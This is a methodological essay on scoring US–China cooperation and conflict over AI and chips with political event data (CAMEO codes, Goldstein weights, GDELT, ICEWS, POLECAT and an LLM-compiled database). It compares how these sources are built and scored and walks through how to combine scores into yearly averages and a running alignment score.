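# Event-data measures of US–China cooperation and conflict applied to technology

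## What a conflict and cooperation score is, and why it is applied to AI rivalry

Event data are dated records of who did what to whom in politics. Human or automated coders take them mostly from news reports and sort them by type of act. Political scientists started the first such collections in the 1970s, and many collections now give each act an event score from −10 for extreme conflict to +10 for extreme cooperation. A series of scores shows whether relations between two countries are improving or worsening, and researchers have drawn such series for the United States and the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, and the United States and China. Researchers can also apply this method more narrowly to what Washington and Beijing do to each other over artificial intelligence (AI) and the chips it runs on.

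A single meeting can show how the coding works. On 31 May 2024, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, met China's defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun, in Singapore on the sidelines of the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference. According to the Pentagon's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Meeting*, Austin stressed the need for open lines of communication between the two militaries and welcomed plans for a working group on crisis communications. He also complained about Chinese military activity around Taiwan and raised China's support for Russia's arms industry.

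To turn this into data, a coder looks at the sentence that reports it. Schrodt and Yonamine (2013), in *A Guide to Event Data*, give the rule: the subject of the sentence is the actor, the object is the target, and the verb settles the type of act. The types come from a fixed list. Schrodt and Yilmaz (2007), in *CAMEO Conflict and Mediation Event Observations Codebook*, set out one with 20 main categories, from public statements up to mass violence. Category 04 is "Consult", and within it code 044 covers a meeting on ground that belongs to neither side. Fan, Wo and Xiang (2025), in *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, a study of politics and trade, gave the Singapore meeting that code and a score of +4.5. Written out with a direction, the row looks like this:

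| Date | Actor | Target | Type of act | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | United States | China | 044, meet at a third location | +4.5 |

The row leaves out everything else about the meeting, including Austin's complaint about Taiwan. A stricter coder might give the complaint a separate row under category 11, "Disapprove", but Fan and colleagues list no such row for 2024. In some databases, the score doesn't even reflect the size of an act. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, notes that GDELT, an automated database of world news, scores acts only by type, so a protest by 10 people scores the same as one by 10,000.

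Scoring events on one scale lets an analyst compare a meeting in 2024 with a missile negotiation in the 1980s. Schrodt and Yonamine describe the method as a formal version of what political analysts already do, which is to read the reports, build a mental timeline and judge from it where things are heading. They argue that doing this informally is subjective and gives inconsistent predictions.

### Pairs and directions

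Researchers call a pair of states a dyad. Fan and colleagues treat the dyad as a single unit, so a tariff is one row for the United States and China together, whichever side imposed it. Others use directed dyads, which record what the United States does to China separately from what China does to the United States. Direction matters a good deal for technology, because a series that mixes an American export control on chips with the Chinese reply cannot show who moved first.

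Meetings are mutual, so they fit awkwardly into a directed record, which has one actor acting on another. CAMEO enters each meeting twice, with the actors reversed, and adds more rows if it takes place in a third country. Parus Analytics' *04*, the codebook page on consultations, gives the example of American and Soviet negotiators returning to Geneva for talks on nuclear missiles in Europe. This produces six events: each side meets the other, each visits Switzerland, and Switzerland hosts each of them. The same rule would produce six rows for the meeting between Austin and Dong, only two of which would belong to the US–China dyad.

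This way of recording events affects what can count as evidence of reciprocity, the tendency of a state to answer cooperation with cooperation and conflict with conflict. In *Relax, Tensors Are Here*, Minhas, Hoff and Ward (2015) plotted monthly counts of friendly and hostile words between the United States and China from 2001 to 2014, with a separate line for each direction. The two lines for friendly words almost coincide. They conclude that these acts happen in tandem or that the other state responds almost immediately. But their database uses an offshoot of CAMEO, and if it records every meeting once in each direction, the lines will tend to coincide even if neither state is reciprocating.

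The lines for hostile words are more informative. They also move together, but a peak often comes mainly from one side. In February 2010, for example, Chinese criticism of the United States jumped, probably because of an American arms sale to Taiwan. Minhas and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the fifty largest economies and found that states tend to respond in kind, but the best single predictor of how one state treats another was how it had treated that state the month before.

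### Words and deeds

Friendly and hostile acts can each be verbal or material. Verbal cooperation covers meetings, negotiations and stated wishes to cooperate. Material cooperation is actual help, such as aid, and includes easing bans. Verbal conflict is criticism, threats or accusations. Material conflict includes armed attacks but also many nonviolent acts, and Fan and colleagues count tariffs, sanctions and export controls among them.

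Words are much more common than deeds in these records, which Minhas and colleagues suggest may be because talking is easier than acting. Fan and colleagues record seven US–China acts for 2024, and these divide unusually neatly, with three cooperative acts that are all words and four hostile acts that are all deeds. The cooperative acts are the Singapore meeting (+4.5), the return of suspended talks on military incidents at sea (+4.0), and a visit to China by the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken (+3.0). The hostile acts include three by the United States: it raised tariffs (−6.5), sanctioned Chinese firms that supplied Russia (−7.0), and added 42 Chinese companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist (−7.0). In the fourth, China held large military exercises around Taiwan (−8.0).

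Acts on AI will probably follow the same pattern, with cooperation mostly verbal and conflict mostly material. A government dialogue on AI is verbal cooperation, and a chip export control is material conflict. Material cooperation would require one side to lift a restriction or provide something of value. Because a round of talks can offset part of a sanction in an average score, separate counts of verbal and material acts are useful alongside it.

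### A year's acts and the state of relations

The seven scores for 2024 add up to −17, or about −2.4 per act. That average describes a flow, meaning how the two governments treated each other in one year. With so few acts, a single one can change the average a lot. Without the Singapore meeting, which was one conversation on the sidelines of a conference, the average would be about −3.6, more than a point lower.

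Relations between two countries also have a lasting state, which changes more slowly than the flow of events, so a single meeting between ministers would usually change it little. Fan (2025), in *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth*, estimates this state with a running alignment score between −1 and +1. The score takes in new acts each year, and the weight on older ones falls by 30 per cent a year, so an act counts for about half as much after two years. In Fan and colleagues' figures, the US–China score fell by roughly 0.26 around the 2018 trade war, which gives some idea of how large a serious deterioration is on this scale.

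Older research on conflict relied on data that change even more slowly. Schrodt and Yonamine call these structural data, such as population, alliances and shared borders, which may stay the same for years. Voting in the UN General Assembly, the usual measure of political closeness, has a different weakness. It measures where countries stand on world issues, so it can mislead about a particular pair. By this measure, as Fan points out, India and Pakistan look increasingly aligned because they vote alike on postcolonial questions, even though they fought two wars in the years his series covers.

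### Enmity in AI race models

The reason for scoring conflict and cooperation over AI comes from theory. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where each can go faster by skimping on safety. The danger in the model depends partly on enmity, meaning how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. An enmity of 0 means a team does not care who wins, and 1 means it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Less enmity means less risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects.

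The model's graphs use enmities of 0.5 and 1, which were chosen for illustration rather than measured, and the model comes with no method for measuring enmity between real rivals. Anyone applying it to the United States and China needs another way to estimate their enmity, or at least to tell whether it is rising or falling. Event scores are one possible source. They are dated and numerical, and they go back to the Cold War, so an analyst can compare one rivalry with another.

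Event scores measure enmity only loosely, though, because they record what governments do rather than which side they want to win. Austin and Dong spent much of their meeting discussing how to keep a military crisis under control, and governments that fear each other have good reason to set up hotlines. A score of +4.5 for that kind of meeting is weak evidence of how either side would feel if the other built a powerful AI first.

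### Why a score needs a baseline

In September 2026, during a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The announcement alone cannot show whether relations are improving, because governments often agree to talk, and mild friendliness is normal in diplomacy. Of the 833,485 acts between pairs of states that Fan and colleagues collected for the years 1950 to 2024, only 18.6 per cent are hostile, and the average score is +3.38.

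An analyst therefore needs a baseline, an earlier or wider series to compare the new act with, and the choice of baseline can change which act looks more unusual. The Singapore meeting scores only about one point above the world average, while the blacklisting of the 42 companies scores more than ten points below it. But against the 2024 average for US–China acts, the meeting is the bigger surprise, at 6.9 points above average compared with 4.6 points below for the blacklisting.

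One year is too short for a baseline. In 1972, during détente, all nine US–Soviet acts in Fan's record are cooperative, with scores from +5.0 to +9.0. A baseline drawn from that year alone would make US–Soviet relations during the Cold War look friendly.

### Building a series for AI

A limited search found no published series of US–China acts specific to AI, though one may exist. *Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator* (2026), the closest work found, covers the relationship in general. It uses 258 significant events from 2021 to 2025 and 14,650 news articles to simulate American opinion of China.

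The parts needed for an AI series already exist. CAMEO has no category for technology, but it does not need one, because its categories describe the form of an act. An export control is coded with other sanctions, and a dialogue on AI is coded with other consultations. The series needs one more column, for the subject of each act. Schrodt and Yonamine note that the Conflict and Peace Data Bank, one of the first event collections, already coded the political issue at stake.

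The work then runs in this order:

1. Choose a record of events. Databases differ in what they count as an event and in how far back they go.
2. Score the acts and combine the scores, into yearly averages and a running alignment score.
3. Build a baseline from the Cold War, the obvious earlier case of two powers competing over a dangerous technology.
4. Record the acts on AI, both cooperative (talks, joint statements, relief from a restriction) and restrictive (export controls, blacklistings, sanctions). Where an act has no published score, the analyst has to assign one by analogy, and that score is an illustration and needs a label to that effect.
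5. Place those acts in the general US–China series, to see whether the two governments treat each other better or worse over AI than over everything else.
6. Test the result with another coder, another database or other weights, and see whether the answer survives.
7. Interpret it, which means deciding how far a record of conduct can stand in for enmity.

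## Choosing a record of events

Databases differ greatly in how many acts they record for the same two countries. For the United States and China in 2024, Fan and colleagues list seven, while the event list in *Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator*, which comes from the policy news service China Briefing, has 34. Pang's *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database* draws 1,772,126 events from GDELT for January 1979 to April 2026, or about 37,000 a year on average.

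The gap arises because Fan and colleagues aim to count only acts likely to change the relationship, while GDELT includes whatever the world's press reports, even routine statements. The act an analyst cares about may be missing from a sparse record or hard to find in a dense one. The choice also depends on who codes the events, which sources and years they cover, and whether anyone still updates the record.

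### Records that people coded by hand

People compiled the oldest records by reading newspapers and coding the events they reported. Charles McClelland's World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS) relied on the *New York Times*. Schrodt (2023), in *PLOVER Event Data Ontology*, lists the WEIS coders as students at UC Santa Barbara, a contractor working for Ronald Reagan's National Security Council, and cadets at the US Naval Academy. He dates the series from 1970 to 2005, but the archived study covers 1966 to 1978, according to Parus Analytics' *Event Data Sets*. The other early collection, Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB), covers 1948 to 1978.

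Both projects ended long before the fight over AI chips, so here they provide a Cold War baseline. CAMEO grew out of WEIS, but its designers merged categories that software could not reliably tell apart, such as warning and threatening, or granting and promising. An analyst who wants to join WEIS to a modern CAMEO series must first merge the same categories in the WEIS data.

### Records that software codes from the news

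The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), produced by the defence contractor Lockheed Martin and others, automated this work. In the conference working paper *Testing Power Transition Theory Using Time Series Trends*, Plithides and Tsai (2022) say that it draws on more than 100 data sources and 250 news sources. They extracted from it 26,564 Chinese acts toward the United States between January 1994 and January 2022, about 950 a year. Their abstract gives a total of 52,189, which also includes Chinese acts toward American allies.

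ICEWS ended in April 2023, so it covers the American chip controls of October 2022 but not the 2024 talks on AI between the US and Chinese governments. Sources differ on when it begins. Plithides and Tsai start in 1994, Fan and colleagues give 1995, and Schrodt gives 1996 for the public release.

Its successor is POLECAT, which uses a coding scheme called PLOVER. PLOVER keeps only CAMEO's broad categories, reduced to 16, among them CONSULT, AGREE, THREATEN and SANCTION. It also adds a "mode" and a "context" to each event, which Schrodt explains as how and why. Older software looked up verbs in a dictionary, one sentence at a time. POLECAT uses neural networks trained on 250 to 500 examples of each category, which process passages of several hundred words.

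Scarborough's *POLECAT Documentation* describes a database drawn from over a thousand sources in seven languages, with events from 2018 onward and new files every week. According to Parus Analytics' *Automated Coding Papers*, the developers planned to extend it back to 2010. In August 2023, Schrodt named two obstacles: the price of the news texts and the computing time, about 16 hours for each week of data. At that rate, the eight years from 2010 to 2017 would take about nine months of continuous computing.

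It is uncertain whether POLECAT is still current in 2026. The Open Event Data Alliance's *PLOVER* describes the data as near-real-time, but neither that description nor Scarborough's is dated. Anyone planning to rely on POLECAT can check the date of the newest file first.

GDELT is still being updated. It has events from 1979 onward, and since February 2015 its second version has updated every fifteen minutes and translated news from 65 languages, as the ONS explains. Pang's extract reaches April 2026, and a commercial service built on GDELT's news stream was still refreshing hourly in July 2026. But some copies are out of date. AWS's *Global Database of Events, Language and Tone (GDELT)* lists Amazon's copy as "Not currently being updated", so an analyst should use the project's own files or Google's BigQuery.

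### A record that a language model compiled

Fan and colleagues started from a language model rather than a stream of news. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with web search, the same long prompt for every pair of countries in every year from 1950 to 2024.

For each pair of states and year, the model first checks that both states existed then. For Russia in 1980, for example, it substitutes the Soviet Union. It then searches its own knowledge and the web, prioritising official government sources, followed by international organisations, news archives such as Reuters and the BBC, and academic sources. The prompt lists six headings with 22 subheadings for the model to search under, ranging from trade policy to sport.

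For each event it keeps, the model writes a name, a description and the most precise date it can find. It picks a CAMEO code from the full codebook, which is included in the prompt, assigns an event score and writes a justification. Finally, it places the whole year in one of nine classes, from active conflict to alliance. An act that involves many states, such as sanctions by a coalition, is entered separately for each pair of states.

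The model therefore selects events as well as coding them, and the prompt's wording affects which ones it selects. Fan and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt. The first produced events of inconsistent size. The second added the headings, which improved coverage of nonmilitary matters. The third required a consistent format and made the model establish the state of the relationship before searching.

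The 2024 list omits both the US–China talks on AI in Geneva that May and the two presidents' statement in November on human control of nuclear weapons. The only blacklisting it includes is of firms accused of supplying Russia's arms industry. These omissions may not matter much for measuring the general state of relations, but an analyst who took AI acts from this list alone would conclude that there was no cooperation on AI in 2024.

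Access is limited too. Xiang announced in *Global Geopolitical Events Database* in April 2026 that the alignment scores for pairs among 24 major countries were available, but did not mention the events themselves. The paper prints US–China event lists for only two years, 2001 and 2024.

### Expert scores and short lists

Tsinghua University's Institute of International Relations publishes a monthly, expert-scored series on China's relations with major powers from 1950 to 2025. *Modeling U.S. Attitudes* uses the values for 2021 to 2025 as the ground truth for its simulated American opinion, which is strange because the series measures relations between governments. The series could be a useful check on the others because it comes from a Chinese institution and doesn't depend on software to read the news. Its scale may differ from the −10 to +10 scale of event scores, so comparing the direction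 of movement is safer than comparing the numbers.

At the other extreme, *Data for: The Changing Character of U.S.-China Economic Relations* lists just 64 measures in the trade war from 1 January 2018 to 15 November 2023. A measure counts if China or the United States directed it only or mainly at the other in order to disrupt trade or money flows for a political goal. Fjellner and Ekelund, two researchers in Sweden, compiled the list from academic work, news, official documents and research institutes, and sorted the measures into types such as tariff, sanction and ban.

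The list covers only escalation. It leaves out events such as a lifted tariff or a round of talks, so its average could never be positive. A technology rule aimed at many countries at once might also fall outside the definition, even if it affected China most.

| Record | Who or what codes it | Years | One entry is | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEIS | People | 1966–1978 in the archived study | An act in a newspaper report | Closed |
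| COPDAB | People | 1948–1978 | An act in a news report | Closed |
| ICEWS | Software | Mid-1990s to 2023 | An act in a news report | Closed |
| POLECAT | Trained neural networks | 2018 onward | An act in a news passage | Uncertain |
| GDELT | Software | 1979 onward | An act, pooled from many articles | Live |
| Fan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1950–2024 | A major event for a pair of states | Scores released in April |
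| Tsinghua | Experts | 1950–2025 | A monthly value for a relationship | Values to 2025 |
| Fjellner and Ekelund | People | 2018–2023 | A measure escalating the trade war | Closed |

### Correcting for the growth of the news

A record built from news reports grows when the press publishes more, even if governments behave as before. Suppose that in one year the press reports 100 friendly acts scored +4 and 50 hostile acts scored −4, for a total of +200. Ten years later, the two governments treat each other the same way, but there are twice as many reports of each kind. The total is now +400, and relations appear to have improved.

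The Political Relations Index measures how China and other governments treat each other. The China Story's *China and the Quad countries* explains that the index uses GDELT events, has a separate series for each direction, and is normalised to remove the effects of media coverage growing over time and of some pairs of countries getting more coverage than others. The China Story does not publish the formula, so other researchers cannot reproduce the index exactly.

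The simplest correction is to divide the total by the number of events. In the invented example, the average is about +1.3 in both years. But an average helps only if the new coverage resembles the old. If the added outlets report quarrels more readily than routine meetings, the average will fall even though neither government has changed its behavior.

Event counts still depend on how well events are documented when a language model compiles them. Fan and colleagues' database has 52,214 events for the 1950s and 197,777 for the 2010s, and they attribute part of the rise to better documentation and digital news. A rising count of US–China acts in any of these records therefore doesn't prove that the two governments act toward each other more often than they used to.

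### Picking out acts on technology

Researchers can't find AI acts by event code in any record that uses CAMEO, because CAMEO has no category for technology. The PKU Analytics Lab for Global Risk Politics' *Event Types* lists consultations, public statements and expressed intentions to cooperate as the most frequent kinds of act in Pang's extract. An AI dialogue would be among these, with the same code as a meeting about fentanyl.

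A newer scheme, GDELT Cloud's *Complete Event Taxonomy*, from the commercial service mentioned above, does have suitable codes, including TE01 for AI capability events and TE05 for "strategic technology control". A chip export control belongs naturally under TE05, but it could also be coded as trade policy (EC04) or under embargoes and sanctions (163). TE01 seems better suited to new AI models than to diplomacy, so government talks on AI would probably still be coded as consultations. The events start only in March 2026, and earlier history is incomplete, according to GDELT Cloud's *Data sources & coverage*.

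Fan and colleagues' subheadings suit an AI series better. Export controls and blacklistings come under economic coercion, bans on 5G equipment under strategic sectors, and accusations of technology theft under technology and space. But each event gets only one subheading, so a summit at which the leaders discussed AI would be filed as a summit. The event records are also not public, so others cannot filter them.

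POLECAT's context field looks promising because it records what an act was about. Schrodt lists only some of the contexts, and these include military, intelligence and economic matters but not technology. With those alone, an analyst could pick out economic sanctions but couldn't separate sanctions on chips from sanctions on steel. Among the older records, the nearest equivalent is COPDAB's coding of the issue at stake.

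**Actor names.** Searching for company names works well for finding blacklistings. CAMEO's actor codes can't replace the names, because they describe an actor only by country and role, such as government, military or business (Parus Analytics lists GOV, MIL and BUS among the roles). They therefore don't distinguish Huawei from a Chinese textile exporter. POLECAT should do better, since it links actors to databases such as Wikipedia. GDELT Cloud also offers a daily feed of changes to government blacklists, including the US Commerce Department's. But a search by company misses every act that names no company, including most diplomacy and any export rule that applies to China as a whole.

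**Keywords.** The text of the news reports is the best guide to an event's subject, but the public versions of ICEWS and POLECAT omit it, and only US government users can get it. GDELT is therefore the practical choice for a keyword search. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026) describes such a search in use in a neighbouring field. Every day, a script searches GDELT's word index of news in over 60 languages for terms such as "ransomware", retrieves the matching articles and removes duplicates. Researchers then check whether each item meets the project's definition of a cyber event.

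The same routine would work for AI with terms such as "artificial intelligence", "export controls" and "semiconductor". It would miss reports that use other words, such as "advanced computing", and would bring in a lot of company news, so the human check is essential. A language model can do part of that check. *Modeling U.S. Attitudes* collected over 30,000 articles with the keywords "China" and "U.S." and used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to discard those irrelevant to US–China relations, which were more than half.

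Older articles are harder to find with GDELT's search tool, which returns at most 250 results and covers the last three months by default, according to the documentation of GdeltForge, an open-source program for handling the full archive.

GDELT has a second database that labels whole articles with themes, people and organisations. GdeltForge can join these labels to events, but only from April 2013, when the second database begins. The bigger problem is that the themes apply to the whole article rather than to individual events. If a report on a summit mentions AI in one paragraph and a warning over Taiwan in another, the join attaches the AI theme to the warning as well.

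The Tsinghua series has one value a month for the whole relationship, so it contains no individual events to filter by topic. An analyst can read all 64 of Fjellner and Ekelund's measures and mark the ones about chips or AI.

### Matching the record to the purpose

Schrodt warns against relying on a single dataset and recommends following hurricane forecasters, who compare several models built independently on different assumptions. That is a good way to test a result, but the best dataset to start with depends on the task.

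GDELT is the clear choice for daily monitoring. It updates every fifteen minutes, and a keyword search with a human check can find a new AI-related act within a day. GDELT Cloud's technology codes could provide an extra alert. Raw GDELT counts are a poor measure of how serious an act is, because a trivial remark can attract more coverage than a major rule change.

Fan and colleagues' scores are the most convenient for a long comparison because they cover both US–Soviet and US–China relations from 1950 to 2024 using one procedure. GDELT does not cover the first three decades of the Cold War, and ICEWS covers none of it. WEIS and COPDAB can serve as a check for those years, since their coders did not have today's hindsight, and the Tsinghua series can do the same for China.

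For acts on AI, a small audited list is better than any of these. The relevant acts number in the dozens, so one person can read the official text of each, record who acted on whom, and explain each code in a note. Fjellner and Ekelund's measures are a starting point for restrictions up to late 2023, and China Briefing's events are one for both cooperation and conflict up to 2025. The later restrictions and most of the talks must come from government announcements and news reports.

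The AI list should use the same rule for including events as the baseline. Fan and colleagues keep only major events. If the AI list included every phone call between officials, it would contain many mildly positive scores, and the two governments would seem friendlier over AI than over everything else merely because the analyst had been more thorough.

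## Scoring acts and combining them into a series

Most of the event scores in use derive from a scale by Joshua Goldstein. WEIS sorted acts into types, such as visits and threats, but researchers disagreed about how to combine the types into one series. Goldstein's *A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data* (1992) gave each type a weight based on the judgment of a small panel of international relations faculty. He then repeated several earlier studies of reciprocity between great powers using the new weights, which made the results slightly more statistically significant.

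The full Goldstein scale, reproduced in *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data*, gives a military attack a weight of −10.0 but the friendliest act, giving military assistance, only +8.3. Ordinary diplomacy gets small weights, such as +1.0 for a meeting and +1.9 for a visit. Some of the ordering is odd, since agreeing to meet or negotiate (+3.0) scores higher than meeting, and threatening a specific nonmilitary sanction (−5.8) scores slightly lower than an act that punishes the target (−5.6).

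### Carrying the weights over to CAMEO

CAMEO has categories that WEIS lacked, so it needed its own table of weights. Schrodt (2007), in *Draft 0.5B1 of a CAMEO scale*, says he made one "in an ad hoc manner on a slow afternoon with a deadline approaching". He matched the codes that had exact equivalents in WEIS, filled in the rest, and moved some of the values beyond about ±7 to make room for distinctions absent from WEIS. Another coding project had tried a large survey of experts instead, but their estimates never converged. Schrodt also reports tests in which small changes to the weights made little difference to results, and says he doesn't like scaled event data in general.

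The two scales are roughly equivalent for visits and threats, but much less so for the acts that matter most in a technology dispute, although Parus Analytics' *CAMEO Event Data Codebook* describes them as roughly equivalent in general. The table below compares the CAMEO weights in Schrodt's *CAMEO Scale* (2007) with Goldstein's weights for the nearest type of act in WEIS. Some of the pairings are only approximate.

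| Act | CAMEO code | CAMEO weight | Goldstein's weight for the nearest WEIS act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation, place not specified | 040 | +1.0 | +1.0 (meet with) |
| Making a visit | 042 | +1.9 | +1.9 (visit) |
| Hosting a visit | 043 | +2.8 | +2.8 (receive visit) |
| Meeting at a third location | 044 | +2.5 | +1.0 (meet with) |
| Negotiation | 046 | +7.0 | +1.0 (meet with) |
| Signing a formal agreement | 057 | +8.0 | +6.5 (make substantive agreement) |
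| Threatening sanctions | 1312 | −5.8 | −5.8 (threat of nonmilitary sanction) |
| Embargo, boycott or sanctions | 163 | −8.0 | −5.6 (act to punish or deprive) |
| Administrative sanctions | 172 | −5.0 | No close match |
| Easing administrative sanctions | 081 | +5.0 | +2.9 (suspend sanctions) |
| Easing economic sanctions | 085 | +7.0 | +2.9 (suspend sanctions) |

Lifting a sanction is worth about as much as hosting a visitor on Goldstein's scale, but two and a half times as much on CAMEO's. The scales differ even more on surrender, which scores +0.6 on Goldstein's and +10.0, the maximum, on CAMEO's. Schrodt's finding that small changes in the weights don't matter is of little help here, because these differences are large.

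Anyone who looks up weights by code number also has to check the codebook edition. Schrodt's March 2007 table lists embargoes under 166, as does an older codebook page, Parus Analytics' *16*. In the September 2007 edition, Schrodt and Yilmaz moved them to 163, the number Fan and colleagues use. In the March table, 163 means "Halt negotiations" and has a weight of −6.5, so looking up the newer code there makes every sanction seem 1.5 points milder than it should.

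### Fitting acts on technology into the codes

Schrodt and his colleagues designed CAMEO for research on third-party mediation, and they expanded its categories for the use of force. Car bombs and roadside bombs therefore have separate codes, while all embargoes, boycotts and trade sanctions share one. The latest edition dates from March 2012, a decade before the American chip controls, so coders have to decide where technology policy belongs.

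An export control on chips could plausibly be given any of three codes. Schrodt and Yilmaz define code 163 as stopping or restricting commercial exchange "as a form of protest or punishment", but a government may present a chip rule as a security precaution and deny that it is punishing anyone. Code 172 is for administrative sanctions, which could describe a regulation, but its definition covers policies that curb civilians' rights, such as curfews and bans on political parties. A coder who takes both definitions literally would use 160, the leftover code for reductions in normal relations. The same chip rule could therefore score −8.0 under code 163, −5.0 under 172 or −4.0 under 160.

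Fan and colleagues code broad sanctions as 163 and targeted ones as 172. This stretches the codebook's meaning of 172, but it suits technology well. A rule that keeps advanced chips from China as a whole goes under 163, and adding named companies to the Entity List goes under 172. An analyst who wants to compare AI acts with Fan and colleagues' baseline should follow the same convention.

The score for a rule that doesn't exist yet depends on the verb in the news report. Schrodt and Yilmaz treat any hostile act forecast in the future tense as a threat, so "Washington will restrict chip exports" is a threat of sanctions and scores −5.8. "Washington is considering restricting chip exports" falls under code 014, "Consider policy option", and scores zero. Reporters could use either phrase for the same leaked plan, so it is safer to record a threat only when a named official or a published document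 commits the government to act.

If the government then imposes the rule, that is a second act with its own code. A ban imposed without warning scores −8.0, while a threat followed by the same ban averages −6.9, so averaging makes a government look friendlier for having made an extra threat.

A relaxed chip ban counts as a concession in CAMEO. Code 085 covers lifting, relaxing or lessening a sanction, and it belongs to category 08, "Yield". Every such act scores +7.0, whatever its motive or extent. A government that eases a ban to please its own chipmakers gets the same score as one that gives way in a negotiation, and allowing sales of one older chip scores as much as abolishing the controls. Letting a sanction lapse also counts, since one of the codebook's examples is the European Union's failure to renew its sanctions against Zimbabwe.

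A promise to ease sanctions has a separate code in category 03, but Schrodt also gives it +7.0. A government that announces a relaxation and later carries it out could therefore score +14 for one change of policy. Recording the relaxation once, on the day it takes effect, avoids the double counting.

Talks are hard to classify. Schrodt and Yilmaz count "holding talks" and "discussions" as negotiation, code 046, which takes precedence over a plain visit or meeting. Applied strictly, this rule would give almost any serious meeting about AI a score of +7.0. But they code their own example of American and Soviet negotiators returning to Geneva for missile talks as a meeting at a third location (+2.5). Fan and colleagues use the lower-scoring codes for all three meetings in their 2024 list, including one they describe as talks. It makes sense to do the same for AI meetings unless the two sides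 are bargaining over terms.

A joint statement usually doesn't count as a formal agreement (code 057, +8.0), which requires the parties to sign or finalise something. If two leaders state a shared view without committing to cooperate on it, the statement is coded 019, "Express accord" (+3.4). An agreement to start a dialogue is coded 036, an intention to meet or negotiate (+4.0). As on Goldstein's scale, a promise to meet scores higher than a meeting, so the announcement of a dialogue can score higher than its first session.

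Analysts who use a newer scheme still have to make these choices. GDELT Cloud has the technology codes that CAMEO lacks, but it gives them no Goldstein score. According to its documentation, a blank score means "not applicable" and never neutral. An analyst who replaced the blanks with zeros would make a hostile year look milder than it was.

### The seven US–China acts of 2024

Fan and colleagues gave Gemini the standard weights as a reference and let it make limited adjustments for context. The table compares the standard weights with the scores they published for 2024.

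| Act | Code | Standard weight | Published score | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence chiefs meet in Singapore | 044 | +2.5 | +4.5 | +2.0 |
| Talks on military incidents at sea resume | 040 | +1.0 | +4.0 | +3.0 |
| Blinken visits China | 042 | +1.9 | +3.0 | +1.1 |
| US raises tariffs | 163 | −8.0 | −6.5 | +1.5 |
| US sanctions firms supplying Russia | 172 | −5.0 | −7.0 | −2.0 |
| US adds 42 firms to the Entity List | 172 | −5.0 | −7.0 | −2.0 |
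| China holds drills around Taiwan | 150 | −7.2 | −8.0 | −0.8 |
| Mean | | −2.83 | −2.43 | +0.40 |

Every act's score changed, by an average of 1.8 points. All three meetings scored higher, perhaps partly because of the prompt. Its scoring guidelines place consultations and routine meetings between +2 and +5, while the standard weights for a consultation and a visit are both below +2. The guidelines also allow a higher score for a first meeting after years of hostility. This may explain why the talks on incidents at sea, which resumed after a two-year suspension, had the largest adjustment.

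On the standard weights, the tariffs are the worst of the four hostile acts and the two rounds of targeted sanctions are the mildest, but in the published list the tariffs are the mildest. This reordering matters more for technology than anything else in the table, because the published list scores a blacklisting two points worse than the standard weight does. The change doesn't show in the mean because the adjustments run in both directions and largely cancel out.

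Fan's list of US–Russia acts for 2022 contains an even bigger adjustment. President Biden's description of Vladimir Putin as a war criminal scores −5.5, while the standard weight for an accusation is −2.0. Severe penalties, though, get similar scores. The sweeping sanctions that the United States and its allies imposed after the invasion of Ukraine score −7.5, only half a point lower than the blacklisting of 42 Chinese companies. Readers can tell from a score of about −7 that a government imposed a serious penalty, but they can tell very little about how much damage it did.

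If an AI act has no published score, the analyst should model one on these published scores instead of the standard weights, because the baseline also uses the published scores. As an illustration, a new blacklisting of Chinese AI companies would score about −7.0. A chip control covering all of China would, also as an illustration, score between −6.5 and −7.5, the published scores for the 2024 tariffs and the 2022 sanctions on Russia, which share code 163.

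### Sums, means and shares of conflict

The simplest way to combine scores is to add them up. The sum is positive when cooperation outweighs conflict, but many small friendly acts can outweigh one grave act. If two governments hold twelve phone calls in a year, at +1.0 each, and one launches a military attack on the other, at −10.0, the sum for the year is +2.0.

Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem. The year of the attack still has a slightly positive mean, about +0.15, and only one in thirteen of its acts, or 8 per cent, is conflictual. A year with two phone calls and one official complaint, which has a weight of −2.0, has a sum and a mean of zero, and 33 per cent of its acts are conflictual. The sum, the mean and the share of conflictual acts therefore all rank the year of the attack as the better one.

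Changing which acts are recorded helps more than changing how their scores are combined. If the record leaves out routine phone calls, as Fan and colleagues aim to do, the attack is the only act of its year and the mean is −10. Consultations and public statements are among the most frequent acts in GDELT's US–China data, so a sum mostly reflects how often officials met. A plain public statement has a weight of zero, which leaves the sum unchanged but pulls the mean toward zero.

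The choice of measure can reverse a trend. In Fan and colleagues' worldwide record, the mean score fell from 3.92 in 1991–2009 to 3.70 in 2010–2024, and the share of conflictual acts rose from 14.7 to 18.8 per cent. On both measures, relations between countries got worse. But the sum of scores per year rose by about 43 per cent, because the later years contain many more recorded acts, most of them friendly.

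The mean is therefore better than the sum for comparisons over time, and the share of conflict is a useful check on it. The share counts a complaint as much as an invasion. For the United States and China in 2024, it is four acts in seven, or 57 per cent, and it would be the same if all four hostile acts had been mild protests. However, the share hardly depends on the weights. Two coders who disagree about whether a chip control deserves −8.0 or −5.0 will still both count it as conflict.

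### The alignment score

Fan and colleagues calculate their running alignment score in four steps:

1. Annual score = the mean of the year's event scores ÷ 10. This puts it between −1 and +1.
2. Discounted total = 0.7 × last year's discounted total + the number of acts this year. The 0.7 comes from a decay rate of 0.3.
3. Updating weight = the number of acts this year ÷ the discounted total.
4. Alignment score = (1 − updating weight) × last year's alignment score + updating weight × this year's annual score.

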